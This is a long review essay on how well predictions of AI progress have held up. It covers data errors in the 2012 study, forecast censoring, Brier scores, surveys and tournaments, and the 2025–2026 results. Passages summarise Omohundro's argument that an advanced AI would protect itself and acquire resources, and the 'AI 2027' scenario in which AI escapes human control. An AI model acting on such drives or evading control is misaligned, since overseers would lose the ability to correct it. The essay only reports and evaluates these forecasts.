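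The database recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The last label apparently covered both experts who relied on their own intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Exactly 62 forecasts had this label and 33 did not, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in the 2012 paper. This suggested that the analysis had mistakenly used the label to mean that the forecaster was an expert. Sotala, who had coded the data, agreed that this must have happened through a misunderstanding.

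An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted a researcher counted as an expert. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, and Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey the robot, counted as an expert. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning for one prediction but not for another. Grace observed that it is less surprising for experts and non-experts to agree "when they are literally the same people".

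She did not think this was the main problem, since such double entries made up only a little over 10% of the data. Only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, though another 30 or so were doubtful for other reasons. But the comparison was too muddled to show anything about expertise, and at most suggested that people who give reasons predict much the same dates as people who don't.

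The mistake had lasted for some time. Armstrong and Sotala repeated the finding in a second paper in 2014. Leaving out predicted dates after 2100, they gave a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. In June 2015, AI Impacts was already warning readers that the result was in doubt. Grace had delayed her account in the hope of redoing the analysis properly, but never found the time.

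Armstrong supplied a partial replacement for her article. He used AI Impacts' four groups of forecasters: researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), other AI researchers, futurists, and everyone else.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
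| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists appear more optimistic than other AI researchers, and the remaining people appear the most pessimistic. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts. If those sizes are right, the 13% in the "others" row is one person.

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. Across all groups, 36% of forecasts fell in that range. The same share of the original 95 forecasts fell in the narrower range of 16 to 25 years, so the cluster around twenty years is less striking than it was in 2012, though the two versions of the data are not strictly comparable.

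The table also does not establish who the real experts are. People who work on AGI know the most about attempts to build it, but they probably chose the work because they already thought it could succeed soon. Comparing experts' predictions with amateurs' would not show whether the experts are right. If the predictions matched, for example, amateurs may simply have been repeating what experts told them.

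In June 2016, Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that he and Armstrong had published the data that let Grace find it. When some people concluded that AI experts must be good forecasters after all, he replied that the correction did not affect three other lines of evidence: experts disagree widely, many old forecasts have proved false, and psychologists have found that expertise is hard to develop in this kind of task. He was right that the correction gave no reason to trust the experts' forecasts, though the evidence from old forecasts has a problem of its own.

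### Forecasts that could not yet have failed

By 2012, the dates of 15 forecasts in the collection had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the number of years between when each of the 15 was made and the date it gave, and saw an "uncanny similarity" between the result and the graphs for the other forecasts. They inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as the earlier ones.

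The difficulty is that a forecast can fail only after its date has passed. Someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2040 could not have been proved wrong by 2012, however foolish the prediction was. Statisticians call this kind of gap in a record censoring. A small invented example shows what it does. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 four people each make a forecast, and that each time they expect AI in 10, 20, 30 and 50 years. By 2012 the forecasts stand as follows:

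| Made in | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead | 50 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990: failed | 2000: failed | 2010: failed | 2030: open |
| 1990 | 2000: failed | 2010: failed | 2020: open | 2040: open |
| 2000 | 2010: failed | 2020: open | 2030: open | 2050: open |

The twelve forecasts have an average time span of 27.5 years, but the six that failed average only about 17. The forecasters had the same habits in all three years. The failed forecasts have a shorter average because the longer ones can't yet be shown to be wrong.

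The 15 failed forecasts were therefore bound to have mostly short horizons. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this objection with a similar example. It adds that a close match between the failures and the whole collection would suggest that forecasting habits had changed, because if they hadn't, the failures should have had shorter horizons. But with only 15 failures and a comparison made by eye, the graphs can't support much of a conclusion either way.

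Armstrong had seen part of the problem. In *AI timeline predictions*, in August 2012, he noted that the failed forecasts included no very long ones. He argued that this was not because too little time had passed, since nobody in the collection had predicted more than fifty years ahead before the 1990s. His argument covers horizons over fifty years but not those of thirty or forty, because a forecast made in 1990 for 2030 could not yet have failed in 2012.

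He also mentioned that in the first decades of computing, people were quite willing to say that AI was impossible. The graphs leave them out because they gave no date, which makes the early forecasts look more optimistic than opinion at the time was.

All 15 forecasts in the collection that had come due by 2012 had failed. This was inevitable, because no such forecast can succeed until the machine exists. The failures show that those 15 forecasts were too early, but not whether the people who named later dates were any better at forecasting.

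### The same forecasts, coded again

A comparison of old and new forecasters is fairer if it includes everyone who made a forecast in each period, whether or not the forecast has failed. AI Impacts made this comparison with the revised collection, published in May 2015. Its researchers had removed duplicates, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, survey results entered as if they were one person's opinion, and entries that were not about general AI. They had also added some forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. The revised collection had 65 forecasts, down from 95 in the original.

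They replaced Armstrong's single year with up to two: the earliest date by which a person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest date at which it implied that AI was still less likely than not to exist. Someone who says "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" supplies only the second kind of date. This system can produce odd results, since a person who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as 3000. But it avoids a weakness in Armstrong's rules, under which "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" might be recorded as dates fifty years apart. The change moved the median forecast only from 2030 to 2033 or 2037, depending on which date is used, so the median does not depend much on who coded the predictions.

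Forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. This may mean that forecasters were not paying attention to what was happening in the field, but AI Impacts pointed out that some reasonable beliefs produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, and sees no reason to change that figure after an uneventful year, will always put the even-odds date about 23 years ahead. Most of the forecasts were also made within twenty years of one another, so opinions had little time to change.

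All six forecasts from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. This treats the forecasts as independent, which is a generous assumption in a small field where the optimists knew each other. Still, the result supports the common impression that the early published forecasts were unusually hopeful. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because respondents to the 1972 survey were much less hopeful.

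The same contrast between people who volunteer a date and people who answer a survey appears in later decades. AI Impacts matched several surveys with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, typically by around a decade, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The likely reason, which a reader of Armstrong's blog post suggested in 2012, is that people are more eager to talk publicly about AI's arrival if they think it is close. MIRI later acknowledged that this probably biased its own collection.

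AI Impacts guessed that this bias makes the dates predicted in public statements too early by less than a decade. It expected a larger bias, around two decades, among groups of people who had entered the field because they were optimistic about it.

### A few social circles

Muehlhauser had helped to commission the original collection. When he returned to the subject in 2016, he asked who the forecasters in the revised version were, and sorted the 65 forecasts into four categories:

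- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close group of futurists who had met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, or who regularly talked to people on those lists.
- 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.
- 29 came from other people.

These figures add up to 75, not 65. The last one should probably be 19, which would make the total right. The first three categories would then account for 71% of the forecasts, which matches Muehlhauser's own summary of "about 70%".

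Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But they all answered roughly the same questions within about two years, so their answers are more like a survey than 23 separate public statements. These answers strongly affect any comparison of forecasts made before and after 2000.

Muehlhauser thought many of the forecasts were in the collection because they were easy for Wang and Potter to find. Both worked for MIRI, which had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had also been very active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. Searchers who knew more people in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. While reading for his study, Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that were missing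 from the collection. He also often found that quoted forecasts differed from the original texts, which Wang and Potter had frequently not consulted.

He took this as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from any pattern in the dates. That seems right for the reanalysis as much as for the 2012 paper. Predictions might cluster around twenty years because of human psychology, or because a few dozen people on the same mailing lists had persuaded each other.

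### Famous predictions, one at a time

Studying a single prediction closely avoids some of these problems. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and tried to judge each by what people could have known at the time.

They thought the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 would have seemed highly reliable at the time. Its organisers had built or programmed computers and knew from experience what was feasible. The organisers had also divided the problem sensibly and knew, for example, that searching through every possibility was hopeless. Computers were already doing mathematics that had required highly skilled people, and nobody had reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. A critic in 1955 could still have raised doubts. The IBM 701, which one of the organisers had designed,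 had 73,728 bits of memory, about 9 kilobytes. Anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's activity was wasted.

Armstrong and colleagues were too harsh when they called the Dartmouth proposal "wildly inaccurate" because the tasks it listed were still unfinished in 2014. McCarthy and his co-authors had promised only a significant advance on one or more of those tasks, and they presented the idea that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence as a conjecture about what is possible in principle. They were too hopeful, but they did not quite make the forecast that people now judge them on.

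Armstrong and colleagues judged Dreyfus much more favorably. They considered him an intelligent outsider with no special knowledge of computers, and found his 1965 paper "astoundingly prescient", especially on the ambiguity of language. They thought his mistake was pushing his points to extremes. By 2014, digital computers could beat anyone at chess, produce understandable translations, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which is full of wordplay.

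The authors were struck that the experts had failed and the outsider had largely succeeded, although a sensible person in 1965 would have trusted the experts. They concluded that it is very hard to tell in advance which outsiders are worth listening to, and that everyone should have been less certain. They did not recommend trusting outsiders in general, because most are wrong.

A reader of Armstrong's online announcement of the paper objected that Dreyfus was in it only because he had turned out to be partly right. Another reader replied that the Dartmouth plan was famous despite being wrong, so correct predictions are not more likely to become famous. The reply is right about experts, but the objection holds for outsiders, because people tend to forget the outsiders who were wrong. The librarian Mortimer Taube published an attack on AI in 1961, four years before Dreyfus. Taube relied partly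 on Gödel's theorem, and Muehlhauser found the first four chapters so unpersuasive that he stopped reading. Readers would have drawn a different lesson from the paper if it had used Taube as its outsider.

Another case was a warning from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would develop certain "drives". Even a machine built only to play chess would try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, because all of these would help it win. Wiener had talked of defiant machines without explaining why a machine with no will of its own might resist its owner, and Omohundro's argument supplied a reason. Armstrong and colleagues thought Omohundro had given strong evidence that an AI could turn out this way, but that he needed further assumptions to show that it very probably would. They therefore rated his paper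 more highly as a warning than as a forecast.

The remaining case that involved dates was the only one that Armstrong and colleagues scored systematically. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil had described the technology of 2009 in detail. They broke his description into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who each judged as many as they could in a random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil had evidently picked 2009 as a round ten years ahead.

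In 531 judgements, the volunteers rated predictions true or weakly true 42% of the time and false or weakly false 46% of the time, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive for predictions that were often quite specific, but admitted that it is hard to tell afterwards how obvious a prediction was when it was made. A separate group of volunteers, working without the random order, rated 57% false or weakly false. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had counted 102 of 108 predictions correct, and 127 of 147. He had published the predictions ten years in advance but had not said what would count as a success, so the score depended heavily on who judged them.

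## Forecasts written to be scored, from 2016 to 2026

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, searched for the results of old long-range forecasts to learn how far to trust its own. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* covers exercises with forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and concludes that it is hard to learn much of value from them. The people who graded Kurzweil's predictions had the same trouble on a smaller scale.

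### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964, apparently from Gordon and Helmer's Delphi study, was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It isn't clear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Another was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

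Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is a good result if they claimed to be 50% sure of each, but a terrible one if they claimed 90%. Graders usually could not tell how hard the predictions had been either, because nobody had recorded what a simple trend line or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time. Hardly any of the organisers had planned to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to take care. Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of several hundred old forecasts, and found the results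 hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

Open Philanthropy thought the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these faults. Tetlock asked experts questions whose answers covered every outcome without overlapping, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. A "dart-throwing chimp" would get that question right one time in three, so Tetlock could measure how much better the experts did. He later ran a forecasting project and called the people who did consistently well superforecasters.

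### The Brier score

The organisers of a modern forecasting tournament fix the wording, the deadline and the rule for deciding the answer before anyone makes a forecast. They then ask for probabilities instead of plain predictions. A common way to grade the answers to yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which for a single question is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all the questions. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

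Here are two invented forecasters answering the same four questions:

| Did it happen? | Bold forecaster | Score | Cautious forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Yes | 10% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.36 |
| **Average** | | **0.22** | | **0.21** |

Both forecasters favored the correct outcome on three of four questions. The bold forecaster scored much better on those three but lost overall because of one confident mistake.

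The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), but a worse 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. The score doesn't adjust for how hard the questions are. People who forecast sport or the weather may get better scores than people who forecast rare disasters just because their questions are easier, so a fair comparison needs forecasters who answered the same questions.

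### Two early tests

AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Benchmarks suit forecasting tournaments because each produces a score on a given date. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on two benchmarks with superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports the results.

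One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from competitions for the best American high-school students. In January 2021, the best program solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50%. The other, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it rose to 68%.

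Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. In mid-2022 he tried again with two forecasts for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges. Two questions are a small sample, but he may have improved because he found out within a year that he had been wrong. People who predicted in the 1960s when machines would reach human level could not find out that quickly.

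A larger test gave a more mixed result. Open Philanthropy commissioned questions on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, and the site offered prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023) compared those answers with the site's combined forecasts in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

Overall, the forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

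Prieto was wary of concluding that AI was improving faster than its effects on the world, because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. The computing questions relied partly on a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. Most of the questions asked for a number, so Prieto used a logarithmic score, which rises with the probability a forecast placed near the true answer. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 30% of them did no better than an even spread. Prieto suggested that the questions were unusually hard or had attracted less effort. An earlier set of AI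 questions, answered by top Metaculus forecasters and specialists in AI safety, had averaged 1.77, but only 11 of those questions asked for a number.

### Asking the researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. That year, 352 people who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

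The researchers did well. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than the median answer and six came later, and the median for a high-school history essay, 2023, was exactly right. Planned Obsolescence reported that progress was faster than the researchers had expected in language and programming, and slower in games and robotics. For instance, they had expected AI to beat the best players at the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people do at around the same time, but neither had happened when Alexander wrote.

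Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. When Alexander graded the new answers, nine milestones had come early and none had come late. This makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because the earliest date in the answers was 2024 and no milestone could yet have been late. Forecasts graded very soon can only turn out to have given dates that were too late, which is the reverse of the censoring problem in the 2012 study.

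Two other results are harder to excuse. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If their probabilities had been well judged, there should have been at most about three such surprises among all 32 milestones. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. A program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but in 2022 the median answer for that milestone was 2027.

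Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a fairly hard task, and give the same number whenever they are asked. For the median milestone, the predicted date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, half the shift that a fixed number of years would produce. If he is right, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were partly lucky, because six years happened to be about right then but was far too long in 2022.

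His grading is also flawed, because his tables for the two surveys disagree about whether AI could already transcribe accented speech and turn a video into a 3D model. He did say that deciding when AI had first achieved something was hard and subjective, so even a fixed question doesn't always have an obvious answer.

### A change of wording worth 77 years

Grace also asked about human-level machines in two ways. She asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. She asked others first about particular jobs, and then when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same.

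They were 77 years apart in 2016, and the gap has persisted. Sarma and colleagues' 2026 review of AGI forecasts gives the figures for the two later surveys.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Most likely, few of the researchers had a firm opinion. Someone who works on computer vision may never have thought about when machines will do every job, and so may make up an answer on the spot. A list of real jobs may also make the question feel harder. Whatever the reason, the dates in both columns are not very reliable. The change over time within each column is more informative, because the wording stayed the same. Between 2016 and 2022, one date hardly moved and the other became later. Over the next year, after ChatGPT appeared, they came forward by 13 and 48 years respectively.

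### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The best recent test of short-range forecasts began around the end of 2024, when 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared their median answers with what happened:

| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
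| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

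The survey's respondents were nearly exact on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one, and too low on the others. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that this wasn't the main reason. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even if they had started from the true figure of about $6.4 billion, tripling it would have given only $19.2 billion.

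They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its own models. The median answers were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median answers have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

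The 421 respondents were not typical. Most had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or posts on X by the survey's organisers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. In other studies, superforecasters expected slower progress and were less accurate.

The clearest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run a large tournament and a standing panel. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached it in July 2025, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters and the tournament's AI experts also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about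 $100 million to $180 million. The forecast from Planned Obsolescence was that the cost would pass $1 billion by 2025.

Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, joined the institute's panel that August. He later checked his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did. AI reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026. Respondents to the earlier survey had less information but predicted the same benchmark almost exactly, so the panel's mistake was not inevitable.

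Most forecasters also expected AI to be able to do three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it could by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Mathematics produced the largest error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In 2025 a quarter of the experts on the institute's panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. In September 2026 AI produced a computer-checked proof for one of them. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and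 Sotala had used in 2012 as an example of progress nobody could date.

### Too slow, too fast and about right

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve at language, code and mathematics, and how much money AI companies would earn. They overestimated how fast it would improve at robotics and some video games, and they expected the public to start worrying sooner than it did. Most of them expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

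People who expected rapid progress have therefore predicted AI's abilities well and its consequences less well. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Advances they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Superforecasters expected the slowest progress, apart perhaps from the general public.

Todd blames part of his own error on arithmetic. If a score is doubling, the same amount of progress that takes it from 2% to 4% will later take it from 10% to 20%, but someone who sees the first rise may expect only another two points. He had also expected the unusually fast progress that began in 2024 to slow somewhat, and it didn't. Superforecasters may have been misled by the same expectation, which usually serves them well because most trends that look extraordinary do fade.

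Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had reasons for wanting to show that the sceptics were wrong. But his conclusion mostly agrees with Steinhardt's contest, the second survey of researchers and the Metaculus results on benchmarks, all of which came from other people.

### Grading "AI 2027"

Some of the best-known recent forecasts are stories rather than lists of questions. "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and then escape human control. The story follows the single course of events they thought most likely. In such a story, AI can arrive earlier than the date by which they thought its arrival more likely than not.

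The organisation behind the scenario has graded it. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. If that continued, an event the scenario places in April 2027 would happen between about July 2027 and February 2028. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. It was too slow in one respect, because its leading company earned $38 billion a year by September 2026, while the real leader, Anthropic, was earning about $65 billion.

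A forecast written as a story is harder to score than one written as a question. In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader asked when the scenario's first two AI systems had been released, since the website shows the dates only through its layout. In another exchange, a reply on the project's behalf denied that the scenario had predicted "continual learning" by the end of 2025, because the story puts it in early 2027. Open Philanthropy found the same difficulties in forecasts from 1964, and here the forecasters are also judging their own work. The most important part of the story, in which AI speeds up its own development and people lose control, also can't be scored yet because its predicted dates haven't arrived. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that in November 2026 the project still expected an AI as capable as an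 AI company's research staff to arrive in 2027.

Kokotajlo had written a similar story in August 2021, before ChatGPT, about the years up to 2026. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) called it "frighteningly accurate". Its accuracy is impressive, but people went back to the essay because it had turned out well, and few would interview someone about a bad forecast from 2021.

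Grades for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that forecast AGI by 2027, vary by grader. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three of its eight major predictions on track, two open, two too early to judge, and one clearly wrong, which was that models anyone can download would decline. *How did Leo do?* (March 2026) used Claude, an AI model, for the main analysis.

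### What a one-year score says about a thirty-year date

The forecaster who did best on last year's questions may still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. The main reason for caution, given by Sarma and colleagues, is that AGI has not arrived by their definition, so nobody has a record of predicting it, and a person who is good at short, exact questions can be bad at long, vague ones. AI researchers lack superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting, superforecasters lack their knowledge of AI, and nobody has shown which matters more.

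Among Epoch AI's respondents, those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected a longer wait, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Although their dates were far apart, a year of results could not show which group was closer to being right. One likely reason is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. The economist Ege Erdil, for example, expects human-level AI to take decades because he thinks a program can do very well on tests and still be a long way from replacing a worker.

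Research outside AI also provides little evidence about long-range forecasts. Most questions in Tetlock's later project looked one to six months ahead. His earlier project included 10-year and 25-year forecasts, but only a few of the 10-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005. Accuracy fell between the one-year and five-year questions, though by less than people often claim. Prieto found no fall on AI questions, but compared periods of less than a year with periods of about two years.

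Still, the errors matter for long-range dates. Many people gave late dates because they wrongly expected machines to be slow to learn mathematics or programming, and they have good reason to bring those dates forward. People whose late dates depend on robots, or on how slowly companies change, have much less reason to do so. The Metaculus forecast for AGI, which uses an easier definition than most, moved from about 2070 to about 2033 in the six years to early 2026. At least one of those dates must be badly wrong, and the forecast could move a long way again.

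The review by Sarma and colleagues itself warrants some caution. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting, while people directed and checked the work. The review repeats as a finding that expert predictions of AI were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. Grace had shown ten years earlier that this claim came from a misread spreadsheet column.

### The measurements behind the dates

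Many long-range forecasts get their dates by extending a trend. A popular choice is the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019, and since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months. Five more doublings, enough to go from one-day tasks to tasks of about a month, would take nearly three years at the slower rate and about a year and a half at the faster one.

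Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to make a forecast of this kind and found that the public data were not sufficient. To predict ability from computing power, a forecaster needs both figures for the same systems, and only seven of the 62 systems in Costa's sample had both. Companies had mostly stopped publishing the computing power behind their best models, and METR had not measured any of the 35 downloadable models.

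Costa also found that 73% of the measurements in the sample came from METR's programme. Anything unusual in METR's choice of tasks would therefore affect most of the evidence, and there is too little from other sources to reveal it. METR then revised its test. Judging by seven systems measured on both versions, a system that scores twice as high as another on the old version scores about 2.3 times as high on the new one, so an eightfold gap (three doublings) becomes about twelvefold. A forecaster who joins the two sets of results into one line may see an acceleration that comes partly from the change of test.

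With only seven systems, the size of that effect is uncertain. Costa chose the 62 for a particular purpose, so the percentages don't describe all AI research. The audit shows that a date calculated from these trends is much less certain than the neat curve makes it look. It doesn't show that progress is slower than it looks, since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis whichever version of a test METR uses.

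### Who saw it coming?

By 2026 the scores had become part of an argument about whom to trust. Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 and came away worried that people who could be helping the poor were distracted by a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says his worry was plainly a mistake. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They weren't, and he now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed, while the small community worried about AI includes people who are "startlingly good" at it.

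Matthews has some scored evidence. Two of the people he names, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, came third and fourteenth out of 421 respondents in the survey on 2025. He also points out that Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when the real figure was heading for $650 billion or more. But Matthews has an interest in the answer, because he works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has spent years funding work on AI risk.

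Matthews's case is strongest on the general direction of AI and weaker on dates. Cotra's own well-known 2020 model for Open Philanthropy put AGI at around 2050, and later versions with newer data give about 2030. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, recalls checking many futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding both the results and the reasoning generally wrong. Matthews also mentions one group of futurists whose speculation went badly astray. A community that looks prescient in 2026 may be the one that happened to be right, out of several that were equally confident.

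Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum raised different objections in comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*. One wrote that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before the safety movement, and doubted that the movement had changed much, since companies would have wanted reliable products anyway. Another suggested that early talk of powerful AI might have made things worse by inspiring the founders of the leading companies and starting the race sooner. These are serious objections to the claim that the movement did good, but they don't show that its predictions were wrong. A third reader, who had once thought AI was "a nothingburger", made this distinction and agreed with Matthews about the predictions.

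Other critics reject the predictions altogether. According to Wennerberg, the technology writer Paris Marx calls the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that helps AI companies advertise their products. That claim about motives can't settle whether a forecast was accurate. As one reader of Astral Codex Ten wrote in a discussion of Cotra's model, guessing at forecasters' motives is easy to justify but more misleading than looking at their record. The record is clear on mathematics, where Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthrough. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

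Williams is a more careful sceptic. He accepts that the people he affectionately calls crazy have out-forecast many of their critics on what AI can do and are right about the direction. He doubts them on speed and scale, and expects AI to improve itself more slowly and change the world more gradually than they think. The scores so far are consistent with his view, since forecasters underestimated AI's abilities while the economy changed little, but they are also consistent with the view he doubts, that the large effects will come later and suddenly.

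Some of the most alarming forecasts now come with a probability and a deadline. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year AI would have killed or enslaved people, or done enough collateral damage to stop them living normally. If life is still normal in November 2027, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04. A forecast of 1% would score 0.0001, but both forecasters would have thought a normal year the most likely outcome.

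## The early dates and warnings compared with events up to December 2026

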